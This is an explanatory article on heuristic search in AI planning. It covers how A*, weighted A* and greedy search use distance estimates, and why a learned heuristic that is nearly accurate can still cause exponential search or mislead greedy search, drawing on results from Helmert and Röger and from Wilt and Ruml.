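# Why a nearly accurate learned heuristic can still fail: estimation error, ranking and search

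## How a search program uses an estimate of the distance to a goal

Heuristic search is a family of methods for finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Planning a route by road is a familiar example. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) also mentions telephone routing, circuit-board layout and mechanical theorem proving. These problems usually have far more possible situations than a computer can examine, so the program needs a way to choose which ones to examine first. It usually does this with a number that estimates the distance from a given situation to the goal.

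Programs can learn this estimate from solved examples, but its closeness to the true cost is an unreliable guide to how well it will direct a search. A search can take an enormous detour when the estimate is off by only a few per cent, yet go straight to the goal when it is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### States, plans and the open list

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as which city a traveller is in or which block stands on which. An action turns one state into another and has a cost. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal state. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost. In planning research, a domain, such as stacking blocks, defines the kinds of objects and actions. Each task within a domain has its own objects, start and goal.

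For any state s, h\*(s) is the lowest cost of reaching a goal from s. A program does not start with h\*, since finding it for the start state means finding the cost of an optimal plan. Instead, it uses a heuristic, h(s), to estimate h\*(s). In the road example of Hart and colleagues, h is the airline distance from a city to the destination, which never exceeds the distance by road. A heuristic that never exceeds h\* is called admissible.

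The search also records g(s), the cost of the path it took to reach s. It begins with only the start state on a list of candidates, called the open list. At each step it takes one state off the list, generates every state that a single action can reach from there, and adds those to the list. This step is called an expansion, and it is the usual unit of search effort. If the program finds a lower-cost path to a known state, it lowers that state's g. The search ends when it takes a goal state off the list.

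Algorithms differ in how they pick the next state. Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, cover the whole family with one formula. The search takes the open state with the lowest

f(s) = α·g(s) + β·h(s)

Setting α = β = 1 gives A\*, while α = 0 and β = 1 gives greedy best-first search, which ignores the cost so far. Weighted A\* lies between them, keeping g and multiplying h by some k greater than 1. *Policy-Space Search* (2024) credits weighted A\* to Pohl in 1970 and greedy best-first search to Doran and Michie in 1966.

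### Three searches on one graph

Let S be the start and G the goal, with three routes between them.

| Route | Cost of each action | Total |
|---|---|---|
| S → K → L → G | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| S → M → G | 3, 5 | 8 |
| S → N → G | 9, 1 | 10 |

The heuristic is exact everywhere along these routes except at M, where it is too low.

| State | K | L | M | N | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate h | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
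| True cost h\* | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

A\* expands S first, which puts K, M and N on the open list with scores of 2 + 4 = 6, 3 + 2 = 5 and 9 + 1 = 10. M has the lowest score, so A\* expands it next and reaches the goal, G, at a cost of 8. G joins the open list with a score of 8, but A\* does not stop yet because K has a lower score of 6. Expanding K adds L at 4 + 2 = 6, and expanding L reaches G again at a cost of 6. A\* lowers G's score to 6, takes G off the list and returns the route through K and L, which is the lowest-cost plan. The search takes four expansions, one of which (M) is wasted.

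Weighted A\* with k = 2 doubles the estimate. After it expands S, the scores are 2 + 8 = 10 for K, 3 + 4 = 7 for M and 9 + 2 = 11 for N. The search expands M next and finds G with a score of 8, now the lowest on the list, so it stops after two expansions with a plan that costs 8.

Greedy best-first search compares only h, which is 4 for K, 2 for M and 1 for N, and does not count the cost of 9 to reach N. It therefore expands N, which generates G, and returns the route that costs 10, again after two expansions.

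A\* was guaranteed to find the lowest-cost plan. Hart and colleagues proved that it always does so with an admissible heuristic. Throughout the search, some state on an optimal path is on the open list with the correct g. Its score is at most C\*, the cost of an optimal plan, because h does not overestimate. A goal reached by a higher-cost path has a score above C\*, so A\* takes the state on the optimal path first and cannot return the higher-cost plan.

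With k·h in place of h, the waiting state has a score of at most k·C\*, so weighted A\* never returns a plan that costs more than k times the optimum (here 8, against a limit of 12). This guarantee is looser than that of A\*, but the search is usually much faster. *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011) explains that the weight favors states near the goal, so the search goes deeper before it spreads out. Greedy search has no such limit on the cost of its plans.

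Suppose we correct the error at M, so that h(M) = 5 and the heuristic is perfect. A\* no longer expands M unnecessarily. Greedy search still goes through N and returns the plan with the greatest total distance, because N really is only 1 away from the goal. Chrestien and colleagues point out that, in general, h\* is the best possible heuristic for A\*, apart from ties, but does not always lead greedy search to an optimal plan.

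### How a program learns a heuristic

The airline distance can be calculated from geometry, but most problems have no such convenient estimate, and the choice of heuristic greatly affects how many of them a search can solve. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, ran greedy best-first search on 720 test tasks from eight domains. The search solved 120 tasks with a blind heuristic, which gives no guidance, and 243 with the FF heuristic, a standard one that works in any domain. A heuristic made for one domain can do better still, but writing it by hand requires an expert, which is the main reason for learning one instead.

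The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Collect small tasks from one domain and solve them optimally with an existing planner.
2. Label every state along each optimal plan with its h\*. This takes no extra work, because the cost of the rest of an optimal plan is the h\* of the state where that rest begins.
3. Fit a model, often a neural network, that takes a state and returns a number close to the label.
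4. Use the model as h in a search on larger tasks.

*Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning* (Chen, 2025) followed this recipe with simple linear models on ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The planner had up to 30 minutes for each training task, though the median solved task took seconds. The 900 test tasks included some much larger than any used in training. In Blocksworld, where the program has to restack blocks, the largest training task has 29 blocks and the largest test task has 488, according to Corrêa and colleagues. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, the largest training and test tasks have 4 and 79 boxes, respectively.

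Fitting means choosing the model's parameters, θ, so as to make a regression loss small. In most work that loss is the squared error,

loss(θ) = Σ (h(s; θ) − h\*(s))²

where the sum runs over the labelled states. The choice of h\* as the target is largely one of convenience. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Learning for Planning*, call it the naive approach and explain why people take it anyway: an optimal planner produces the labels automatically, and if the fit were perfect, solving a task would take time proportional to the length of its plan. They also give reasons for doubt. In some domains the models cannot learn h\* at all, and a user who just wants a task solved does not need the optimal plans from which h\* comes.

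Another problem is that the labels cover only states on optimal plans, so the loss omits the states beside those plans, which the search has to reject. As Chrestien and colleagues observe, the loss can therefore be zero while the search is arbitrarily slow, if the model gives low values to states off the path. Labelling those states too would fix this, but it would mean solving a new problem optimally for each one. Dead ends are a smaller problem. Their true h\* is infinite, so whoever trains the model has to substitute a large number, and too large a number can make training unstable.

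A program can also compute targets from its own estimates instead of taking them from an optimal planner. In one form of reinforcement learning, the new target for each state is the lowest sum, over the available actions, of the action's cost and the current estimate for the state it leads to. The program then refits the network to these targets, again by mean squared error, as *Beyond Single-Step Updates* (2025) describes. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) takes its targets from weighted A\* searches guided by the current estimates, so better estimates improve the searches, which in turn improve the estimates. Language models can also write a heuristic as program code, without fitting any numbers. The heuristics that DeepSeek R1 wrote for Corrêa and colleagues solved 373 of the 720 tasks. In *LeanPlan* (2026), the code comes with a proof that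 the heuristic never overestimates.

### Error, order and performance

People judge a heuristic by its numerical error, the order it gives to open states, or the performance of the search that uses it. Numerical error is the gap between h(s) and h\*(s), averaged over some set of states, and regression training reduces it. Order determines which open state ranks lowest when the search compares them. Performance covers how many expansions the search needs, how many tasks it solves within its time and memory limits, and the cost of the plans it finds.

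Suppose that four states are on the open list of a greedy search, and two estimates are available.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | |
| Estimate A | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 445.5 |
| Estimate B | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5 | 6 | 0.3 |

B has a mean squared error of 0.18 and A has one of more than 210,000, so regression training would select B. But the search picks the state with the lowest estimate. With B, it picks state 2, which is 4 away from the goal, even though state 1 is only 3 away. With A, it picks state 1. A also ranks the other states correctly, because multiplying every distance by 100 doesn't change their order. The same is true of any transformation that keeps larger numbers larger.

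This holds only for greedy search. A\* ranks states by the whole score, which is the cost so far, g, plus the estimate. Estimate A would far outweigh g, and the result would be weighted A\* with k = 100, which is close to greedy search. Suppose state 1 had cost 10 to reach and state 2 only 1. The best plans through them would cost 13 and 5, but A\* with estimate A would still take state 1, because its score would be 310 and state 2's would be 401.

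B's mistake also doesn't have to be serious. State 1 stays on the open list, and the search may return to it after one wasted expansion or after millions. We cannot predict how many from a mean error of 0.3.

In Chen's study of 1,152 configurations and up to 1,036,800 searches, no training metric correlated strongly with the number of tasks a model solved. For the three methods that fit h\* directly, the confidence intervals for the correlation between training score and tasks solved stayed within 0.1 of zero. These results don't quite show that accuracy is irrelevant, because Chen measured fit on the training tasks and not on the much larger test tasks. Each search also had only one minute, which gave models that were quick to evaluate an advantage whatever their accuracy.

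A more accurate heuristic can also improve planning, though it does not always. Squared error implicitly assumes that the true cost follows a bell curve around the estimate. *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* (2023) replaces that curve with one cut off below at a known lower bound on the cost. With this change, the heuristics became more accurate and planning improved.

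### Goodhart's law

A heuristic is a proxy, a quantity that a system follows in place of the one its designers care about. Goodhart's law, an adage about proxies, is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Outside economics, the law has come to mean that a measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure.

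Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that at least four different mechanisms lie behind the adage, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, worked them out:

- In the regressional variant, picking the option with the best proxy value also selects for error in the proxy, so the option tends to be worse than it appears.
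- In the extremal variant, strong selection reaches cases so unlike the ordinary ones that the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds there.
- In the causal variant, someone intervenes to raise the proxy and the goal does not follow, because the proxy was never what produced it.
- In the adversarial variant, other agents with goals of their own exploit the proxy.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the causal variant with a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. They illustrate the regressional variant with a basketball team that drafts its players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but anyone who expects the trend to hold fully for the tallest will be disappointed. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact measure, and they concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart was discussing.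 It is also unclear whether a search that goes to the wrong state because of estimate B is an example of any of the four variants.

When an estimate is close to h\*, which of its remaining errors keep the search from going straight to the goal, and would it be better to train for something other than closeness? The same questions arise wherever a program chooses among options by a learned score, such as the score a reward model gives a language model's answers during training.

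## Why A* can need exponentially many steps with an almost perfect estimate

When every action costs 1, A\* with the perfect heuristic can go straight to a goal, so a plan of 47 actions takes 47 expansions if the search breaks ties well. Without a heuristic (h = 0), A\* searches in all directions, and its effort grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Pearl (1981), in *Heuristic Search Theory*, asked what happens between these extremes, and whether a better estimate reduces search enough to justify the computation it requires.

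### Early results on error and effort

Ira Pohl proved in 1977 that if h falls short of h\* by at most a fixed amount, however far away the goal is, the number of expansions grows only linearly with the length of the plan. Gaschnig (1977), in *Exactly How Good Are Heuristics?*, found that the number grows exponentially when the error is a fixed share of the distance to the goal, such as 10%, and polynomially when the error grows no faster than the logarithm of the distance. Pohl and Gaschnig both assumed the worst possible placement of the errors, but according to Pearl the growth is much the same on average.

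Pohl's result is easy to see in the model that Pearl describes, a tree with a single goal in which every state has the same number of successors. A wrong step can only be undone by going back, so after j wrong steps the best route through the current state costs 2j more than the optimal plan. An estimate that is at most c too low can offset this extra cost for at most c/2 steps. For each state on the correct path, A\* therefore expands at most a fixed number of states on wrong branches.

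This argument assumes a constant number of successors per state, a single goal, and no transpositions (states that the search can reach by more than one path). *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) points out that planning tasks commonly break these assumptions. If the number of successors grows polynomially with the size of the task, the effort still stays polynomial for any fixed c. Transpositions are a more serious problem, and they occur in all the common benchmark domains. For example, a robot that has to deliver two balls one at a time can start with either and end up in the same state, so both choices can be part of an optimal plan. A planning task may have millions of states on optimal plans at each depth, whereas Pearl's tree has only one.

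### An estimate that is always slightly too low

Helmert and Röger, who worked at the University of Freiburg, studied tasks in which every action costs 1. They gave A\* the heuristic

h(s) = max(h\*(s) − c, 0)

where c is a whole number such as 1 or 2. The estimate is c too low everywhere, except that it never drops below zero. They call such a heuristic almost perfect, and no planner is likely to have one in most domains. For the benchmark domains where finding an optimal plan is NP-hard, a fast program that computed it would prove that P = NP. It is also the worst case among admissible heuristics with an error of at most c, because every other one is at least as high in every state.

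To measure the effort, they defined N^c as the number of states s with

g(s) + h(s) < C\*

where g(s) is the lowest cost of reaching s and C\* is the cost of an optimal plan. A\* has to expand all of these states before it can stop. A goal on the open list has a score of at least C\*. Now take any state that counts toward N^c and follow a cheapest path to it from the start. Scores never fall along such a path with this heuristic, so every state on it also scores below C\*. Until A\* has expanded them all, one of them is on the open list with a better score than any goal. N^c leaves out states that score exactly C\*, some of which A\* may expand too, so it is a lower bound.

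The inequality holds exactly when g(s) + h\*(s) < C\* + c and g(s) < C\*. The sum g(s) + h\*(s) is the cost of the cheapest plan through s. N^c therefore counts the states that the search can reach in fewer than C\* steps and that lie on some plan less than c steps longer than the optimum. For c = 1, these are all the non-goal states on optimal plans, so an error of a single step makes A\* visit every one of them.

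### Balls, passengers and blocks

In the Gripper domain, a robot with two arms carries n balls from one room to another. The number of reachable states is

S = 2·(2ⁿ + 2n·2ⁿ⁻¹ + n(n − 1)·2ⁿ⁻²)

The factor 2 comes from the robot's two locations, and the three terms correspond to states in which it carries no ball, one or two. Helmert and Röger proved that for an even n of at least 4, N^1 and N^2 both equal S/2 − 3, and N^c equals S − 2n − 2 for every larger c.

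With an even number of balls, an optimal plan carries two on every trip, but it doesn't matter which two. Any division that leaves an even number of balls in each room, counting those in the robot's arms as part of the room it is in, therefore occurs in some optimal plan. About half of all states lie on optimal plans for this reason. A division into odd numbers requires one extra round trip between the rooms, which takes 2 steps, so A\* also has to expand nearly all of those states once the error c reaches 3. With an odd number of balls, one trip carries a single ball anyway, and A\* has to expand all but three of the reachable states even with an error of 1.

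| Balls | Optimal plan length | Reachable states | Forced at c = 1 | Forced at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 256 | 125 | 246 |
| 8 | 23 | 11,776 | 5,885 | 11,758 |
| 12 | 35 | 376,832 | 188,413 | 376,806 |
| 16 | 47 | 10,092,544 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

A computer can handle five million states, but each extra pair of balls multiplies that number by about five. For 42 balls, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ states at c = 1.

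The second domain, Miconic, involves an elevator. In the chosen tasks, n passengers wait on different floors, and all want to go to the bottom floor, where the elevator starts. An optimal plan collects everyone in one round and takes 2(n + 1) steps. Each passenger is waiting, on board or delivered, and the elevator can be on any of n + 1 floors, so there are 3ⁿ(n + 1) states. Delivering some passengers early and going back for the rest adds at most 3 steps. If the estimate is off by 4, A\* can't rule out these longer plans, so it must expand all but (2ⁿ − 1)(n + 1) of the states. For 10 passengers, the optimal plan has 22 steps, and A\* must expand 638,286 of the 649,539 states.

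A hard family is easy to construct in Blocksworld too. Suppose the robot has to turn n separate two-block towers upside down. At any moment each tower can be untouched, half finished or done, so at least 3ⁿ arrangements lie on optimal plans. A less obvious family has only one tower of n blocks, and the goal is the same tower with its top block moved to the bottom. Every optimal plan puts the top block on the table, sets the next n − 2 blocks aside, places the bottom block on the former top block and then rebuilds the rest.

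The robot has a choice about where to set blocks aside. It can put each one on the table or on top of any pile it has already started, because the blocks it sets down later are the ones it needs back sooner. With k blocks set aside, the possible arrangements are the ways of dividing k things into groups. Their number is the Bell number B_k, which is 1, 1, 2, 5, 15 and 52 for k from 0 to 5 and has reached 4,213,597 at k = 12. All of these arrangements lie on optimal plans, and counting the states gives

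N^1 = 4·(B₀ + B₁ + … + B₍ₙ₋₃₎) + 3·B₍ₙ₋₂₎ + 1

The factor of 4 arises because each arrangement occurs both while the robot is taking the tower apart and while rebuilding it, and each time the robot's hand can be empty or full.

| Blocks | Optimal plan length | Forced at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 15 |
| 8 | 28 | 914 |
| 12 | 44 | 453,698 |
| 13 | 48 | 2,605,383 |
| 14 | 52 | 15,924,744 |

With 14 blocks, the estimate at the start is 51 and the true distance is 52, an error of less than 2%. A\* still has to expand almost 16 million states to return a 52-step plan.

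Helmert and Röger chose these elevator and block tasks to demonstrate the effect and left average cases to future work. That selection is not a concern in Gripper, where tasks differ only in the number of balls. They also computed N^c for tasks from the International Planning Competition. They ran A\* until it found a goal, continued through all states with scores up to C\* + c − 1, worked backward from the goals to get the true distances, and counted the forced states. In Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, one task with a 44-step plan had 17,617 forced states at c = 1 and 1,173,096 at c = 4. The counts were much lower for the competition's Blocksworld tasks. The largest they report has a 30-step plan, with 411 forced states at c = 1 and 21,135 at c = 5. They describe the data for these two domains as less conclusive than for Gripper and Miconic, but with a similar trend.

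### Where the order goes wrong

If we subtracted c from h\* in every state, including goals, every score g + h would drop by c, the order of the open list would stay the same, and A\* would search exactly as it does with h\*. The actual heuristic differs only near a goal, where it stops at zero instead of going negative. A state at least c steps from a goal has its score lowered by the full c. Closer states get a smaller reduction, and a goal gets none because its h\* is already 0.

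In Gripper with 4 balls, an optimal plan has 11 steps. With h\*, every state on an optimal plan scores 11, including the goal, so A\* can finish in 11 expansions if it breaks ties well. With c = 1, the start scores 0 + 10 = 10, as do the other 124 non-goal states on optimal plans, but the goal still scores 11. A\* expands lower-scoring states first, so it needs at least 125 expansions before it reaches the goal.

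For c = 1, this is the only change in the order. Every non-goal state is at least one step from a goal, so all their estimates are lowered by 1 and their relative order stays the same. No information about distance is lost, since adding 1 back to the estimate for every non-goal state would restore h\*. With a real heuristic, however, the error varies from state to state and the user doesn't know it.

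Scaling a heuristic down slightly can have the same effect as the cut-off at zero. Fukunaga (2026), in *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau*, multiplied a heuristic by a number α slightly below 1. If we do this to h\* with α = 0.999, a non-goal state s on an optimal plan scores C\* − 0.001·h\*(s), which is below C\*, so A\* must expand every such state before it accepts a goal. Fukunaga proved that the same happens for every α below 1, however close, because A\* must now expand each state that it could previously have skipped at a score of C\*.

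An equally large error in the other direction does not cause this problem. Suppose h overestimates by c in every non-goal state and is 0 at the goals, and each action still costs 1. The non-goal states keep their order, and those on optimal plans score C\* + c. When A\* generates a goal from one of them, the goal scores C\*, which is lower than anything else on the open list. The search then stops with an optimal plan, even though the heuristic is not admissible. A model trained with squared error will overestimate in some states and underestimate in others, so neither case describes it exactly, and N^c is not a lower bound on its search effort.

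### The cost of proving that a plan is optimal

With the estimate max(h\* − c, 0), greedy best-first search expands far fewer states than A\*. From a state d steps from the nearest goal, some action leads to a state d − 1 steps away, and none leads closer. While d is greater than c, that action lowers the estimate by 1, so greedy search always moves one step closer to a goal. After C\* − c expansions, it has found a state c steps from a goal.

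There the estimate is 0 and gives no further guidance. If the search expands tied states in the order it found them and stops once it generates a goal, it needs at most b + b² + … + b^c more expansions, where b is the largest number of successors of any state. This bound can be large, but it does not depend on the length of the plan. With c = 1 and 16 balls in Gripper, greedy search finds a 47-step plan in 47 expansions, while A\* needs at least 5,046,269 expansions to find a plan of the same length.

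Greedy search cannot prove that its plan is optimal. To prove that a 47-step plan is optimal, A\* has to rule out a plan of 46 steps by checking every state whose score is 46 or less. If the estimate is always 1 too low, that includes every state on every optimal plan. Helmert and Röger write that the main difficulty "lies in proving that no shorter plan exists", not in finding the optimal plan. Pearl had similarly complained in 1981 that search with admissible heuristics spends a disproportionate amount of time on equally good alternatives.

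Search can need far fewer expansions when it doesn't have to guarantee an optimal plan. If weighted A\* doubles the same estimate, a state on an optimal plan scores C\* + h\*(s) − 2, so the score falls with each step toward the goal. In the 16-ball task, the search finds an optimal plan in 48 expansions, although it guarantees only a cost of at most 94, twice the optimum. *Predicting the Performance of IDA\* using Conditional Distributions* (2014) notes that multiplying a heuristic by a weight can often reduce exponential effort to polynomial effort.

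This also explains a contrast described at the start of Helmert and Röger's paper. Two leading optimal planners of the time could solve no more than 8 of the 20 standard Gripper tasks, and plain breadth-first search also solved those 8 quickly. FF, a planner that does not try to find the shortest plan, solved all 20 in a few milliseconds.

### Ties under the perfect heuristic

Even with the perfect heuristic h\*, A\* needs a rule for breaking ties, because every state on an optimal plan has the same score, C\*. Fukunaga proved that when all actions cost 1 and the heuristic is perfect, choosing the tied state with the lowest h gives the fewest expansions, and choosing the one with the highest h gives the most. In Gripper with 16 balls, A\* expands 47 states with the first rule and 5,046,238 with the second. Of the states on optimal plans, the second rule lets A\* skip only 31 of the 32 that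 are one step from the goal.

Breaking ties in favor of low h isn't always best when action costs vary, because a state can be close to the goal in cost but many actions away. In one of Fukunaga's examples, two routes have the same total cost, but one starts with a high-cost action followed by many low-cost ones, and the other starts with a low-cost action followed by a single high-cost one. A\* with h\* and the low-h rule takes the long route, while the opposite rule finishes after one more expansion. Zero-cost actions can also produce large groups of tied states, and Asai and Fukunaga found in *Tie-Breaking Strategies for Cost-Optimal Best First Search* that the choice of rule significantly affects performance in such tasks.

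However, Fukunaga observes that no tie-breaking rule can reduce N^c. The states counted in N^c all have scores strictly below C\*, so they are not tied with the goal.

### How the number of good plans limits the benefit of accuracy

Accuracy can still be very valuable when good plans are rare. Dinh, Russell and Su (2007), in *On the Value of Good Advice*, analyzed trees that can contain any number of goals. Each state has b successors, the nearest goal is at depth C\*, and the admissible heuristic is never more than a fraction ε below h\*. They proved that A\* expands at most

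2·b^(ε·C\*) + C\*·N_ε

states, where N_ε is the number of goals at a depth of less than (1 + ε)·C\*. The first term covers the part of the tree near the start, where the error is large enough to hide almost any mistake. The second covers the paths to goals that are nearly as close as the best one. With b = 2, C\* = 40, an error of 10% and ten near-optimal goals, the limit is 32 + 400 = 432 expansions. A search without a heuristic may need about 2⁴⁰, or roughly a trillion. But if there are a billion near-optimal goals, the limit rises to 40 billion.

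Dinh, Dinh and colleagues (2012) extended this work in *The Time Complexity of A\*, with Approximate Heuristics on Multiple-Solution Search Spaces*. They constructed a tree with so many nearly optimal goals that A\* expands at least b^(C\*−1) states, even when the admissible heuristic is only slightly below h\*. Outside one branch of this tree, every state at depth C\* is a goal. With two successors per state and a depth of 20, A\* expands at least 524,288 states, even though at least half of all sequences of 20 actions are optimal plans. They say that this partially explains Helmert and Röger's planning results.

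Gripper doesn't have that many goals, but it has many paths to each state, which has the same effect in their analysis. To apply their limits to a graph, they unroll it into a tree with a separate copy of each state for every path that leads to it. A single goal that the robot can reach by carrying the balls in a million different orders then counts as a million goals.

They also tested how error affects search effort on two kinds of problems. The first was the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The heuristic came from an approximation algorithm with an adjustable error. For most instances, the logarithm of the number of expansions rose almost in a straight line as the allowed error went from 50% to 100%, so equal reductions in error cut the effort by about the same factor. They found a similar relation for partly filled Latin squares, where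 they knew a solution in advance and could control the error exactly. Both search spaces had relatively few near-optimal solutions, unlike Gripper.

### What to improve instead of the heuristic

Helmert and Röger conclude that beyond a certain point, refining the estimates is "basically fruitless" unless they become perfect, and they recommend changing other parts of the search. Their lower bound applies to algorithms that rely only on expansions and an admissible heuristic. It does not cover programs that use further information to discard states, or fundamentally different methods such as symbolic search, which handles whole sets of states at once. Ruml's lecture slides, *Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, therefore overstate the result by presenting it under the heading "Optimal Search is Provably Impractical".

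In Gripper, a program can avoid the exponential search because the balls are interchangeable, so it needs to record only how many are in each place. If it also treats the robot's two arms as equivalent, only 6n states remain for n balls. For 16 balls, that reduces 10,092,544 states to 96, few enough for A\* to search them all with a mediocre heuristic or none. Helmert and Röger noted in 2008 that this technique, called symmetry elimination, solves Gripper tasks of any size in low-order polynomial time, but that there were still few clean, general ways to exploit symmetry in planning.

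Their other main suggestion is to simplify the problem before searching, so that the search wastes less time on irrelevant actions. They also looked at Rolling Stone, a program for Sokoban. It solved 5 of 90 standard puzzles with only a basic heuristic search and a table of states already seen, and 57 with all its enhancements. But many of those enhancements would not lower N^c. Trying promising moves first helps only among states that score exactly C\*, and detecting dead ends adds nothing to a heuristic that already recognizes them all. Some other enhancements give up the guarantee of an optimal plan.

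A user who needs only a reasonably good plan can give up that guarantee too and search greedily. But greedy search did well here because max(h\* − c, 0) ranked all states more than c steps from a goal correctly. An estimate with uneven errors may rank some of them in the wrong order, even if its errors are smaller on average.

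## How a more accurate estimate can mislead greedy search

Work on a heuristic rarely improves it equally in every state. This unevenness does little harm to A\*. One admissible heuristic dominates another if it is at least as high in every state, and apart from the effect of ties, A\* normally expands no more states with the dominating heuristic. Greedy search has no such guarantee. *Building a Heuristic for Greedy Search* (Wilt and Ruml, 2015) reports a dominating heuristic that halved the work of A\* but made greedy search do 47 times as much work.

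### Twelve disks on four pegs

In the Towers of Hanoi, disks of different sizes stand on a few pegs, and the player moves one disk at a time without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Wilt and Ruml used 12 disks and four pegs, which allows about 16.8 million states. They drew 51 random starting states, and from each the search had to gather all the disks on the first peg.

Their heuristics came from pattern databases, which are tables of exact costs for a simplified version of a problem. The first database covered the eight largest disks and ignored the other four. That leaves only 4⁸ = 65,536 states, so a program can compute the fewest moves from each one to the goal in advance. To estimate the distance from a state of the full puzzle, the search looks up the positions of its eight largest disks. The estimate is never too high, because any solution of the full puzzle also solves the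 simplified one.

A second table did the same for the four smallest disks. Each move shifts only one disk, so no move counts in both tables, and the sum of the two entries is still admissible. In every state, the sum is at least as high as the first entry alone and therefore at least as close to h\*.

| Cost of a move | A\*, one table | A\*, both tables | Greedy, one table | Greedy, both tables |
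|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all disks | 4,618,913 | 2,153,558 | 771 | 36,023 |
| Higher for large disks | 329,761 | 239,653 | 892 | 4,663 |
| Higher for small disks | 9,896,145 | 3,412,080 | 730 | 559,250 |

The numbers are average expansions. Under all three cost rules, the second table reduced expansions for A\* and increased them for greedy search. When the small disks cost the most to move, greedy search needed 766 times as many expansions with the second table as with the first.

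With one table, greedy search never has to accept a higher estimate to reach the goal. Suppose the estimate is 9. Some move of a large disk would lower it to 8, but small disks may be in the way, on top of that disk or on the peg where it has to go. The search can always move them to the two other pegs, because small disks can stand on any larger disk. The estimate stays at 9 while they move, since the table ignores small disks, and drops to 8 when the large disk moves. Each arrangement of the large disks goes with only 256 arrangements of the small ones, so the next drop is always close. Once the estimate reaches 0, only the small disks are left to arrange, and the table gives no guidance for that.

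With both tables, moving the small disks can raise the estimate. If they are already on the first peg, they have to leave it before any large disk can go there, and moving them off raises the value from the second table. Planning researchers call a similar difficulty the Sussman anomaly, in which a program has to undo one finished part of a task to complete the whole.

### Two states in the wrong order

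*Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search* (Wilt and Ruml, 2016) illustrates the problem with two states, one near the goal and one far from it.

| | Near state | Far state |
|---|---|---|
| Large-disk table | 1 | 9 |
| Small-disk table | 9 | 0 |
| Sum | 10 | 9 |

The large-disk table ranks the near state first, while the sum ranks the far state first even though it is the more accurate estimate. If the small disks in the near state are stacked on a peg where they block nothing, that state's true distance is exactly 10, with one move for the last large disk and nine for the stack. In the far state, the small disks are on the target peg, and all four have to leave and come back. That takes at least eight moves on top of the nine for the large disks, so the true distance is at least 17.

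The second table reduces the near state's error from 9 to 0 but leaves the far state's estimate at least 8 too low. If the far state is exactly 17 away, the average error falls by more than half. But the two states swap places on the open list, so greedy search now expands the far state, and every descendant it can reach through estimates of 9 or less, before it expands the near one.

The cost rules change how much the second table contributes to the sum. When the cost of moving small disks is high, the table's entries are large and the misleading part of the estimate outweighs the useful part. When that cost is low, the large-disk table makes up most of the sum, so the estimate misleads the search less.

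Wilt and Ruml compared many tables for this puzzle, and the ones that led to the fewest expansions in greedy search also all produced plans of very high quality.

### Low estimates that lead nowhere

A state lies in a local minimum if every path from it to a goal passes through a state with a higher estimate. Greedy search expands states with low estimates first, so once it enters a local minimum, it tends to search the whole region before leaving. The large-disk table has no local minima except the one that contains the goal, but the sum of the two tables has many.

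The most damaging local minima have an estimate of zero, because no state on the open list can have a lower one. Wilt and Ruml studied these minima in a sliding-tile puzzle with 11 numbered tiles in a three-by-four frame. The puzzle is small enough that they could test all 462 pattern databases that track six tiles.

| Tiles in the table | Greedy expansions | A\* expansions |
|---|---|---|
| Right column and bottom row | 258 | 1,251,260 |
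| Checkerboard pattern | 11,583 | 1,423,378 |
| Tiles that start farthest from their places | 8,530 | 480,250 |
| Average six-tile table | 17,641 | 1,609,995 |
| Worst six-tile table for greedy search | 193,849 | 2,168,785 |

A\* needs only 14% more expansions with the checkerboard than with the right column and bottom row, but greedy search needs 45 times as many. In both cases the estimate reaches zero when the six tracked tiles are in place. If these are the right column and bottom row, the other five tiles form a two-by-three puzzle with 360 solvable arrangements, which the search can go through without moving the tracked tiles. With the checkerboard, the remaining tiles usually can't reach their goal positions unless a tracked tile moves out of the way, which raises the estimate again.

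Choosing the tiles that start farthest from their places is a technique for A\*, since it maximizes the starting estimate. Compared with choosing the right column and bottom row, it cut A\*'s work by more than half but multiplied greedy search's work by 33. A smaller table can also work better for greedy search. When Wilt and Ruml removed tile 3 from the right column, A\* ran out of memory on three of the test puzzles, but greedy search needed 3,006 expansions, still far fewer than with the larger checkerboard table.

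In TopSpin, the aim is to sort 12 numbered disks in a loop, using a turnstile that reverses the order of four neighboring disks at a time. If the estimate comes from a table that tracks only disks 0 to 5, it is zero when every disk is in order except that 10 and 11 are swapped. But reversing four disks amounts to two swaps, so reversals confined to disks 6 to 11 can't undo a single swap. Reaching the goal requires moving a tracked disk out of place. The 720 states with an estimate of zero therefore form two separate regions of 360, and only one contains the goal.

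A table for seven disks is more accurate, but it splits the zero-estimate states into 12 regions of 10 states each. The search is more likely to enter a wrong region, but each region takes less time to search, so the two effects roughly cancel out. As the tables grew from five tracked disks to eight, A\* expanded far fewer states, while the number expanded by greedy search changed little.

### Why the size of a local minimum is not enough

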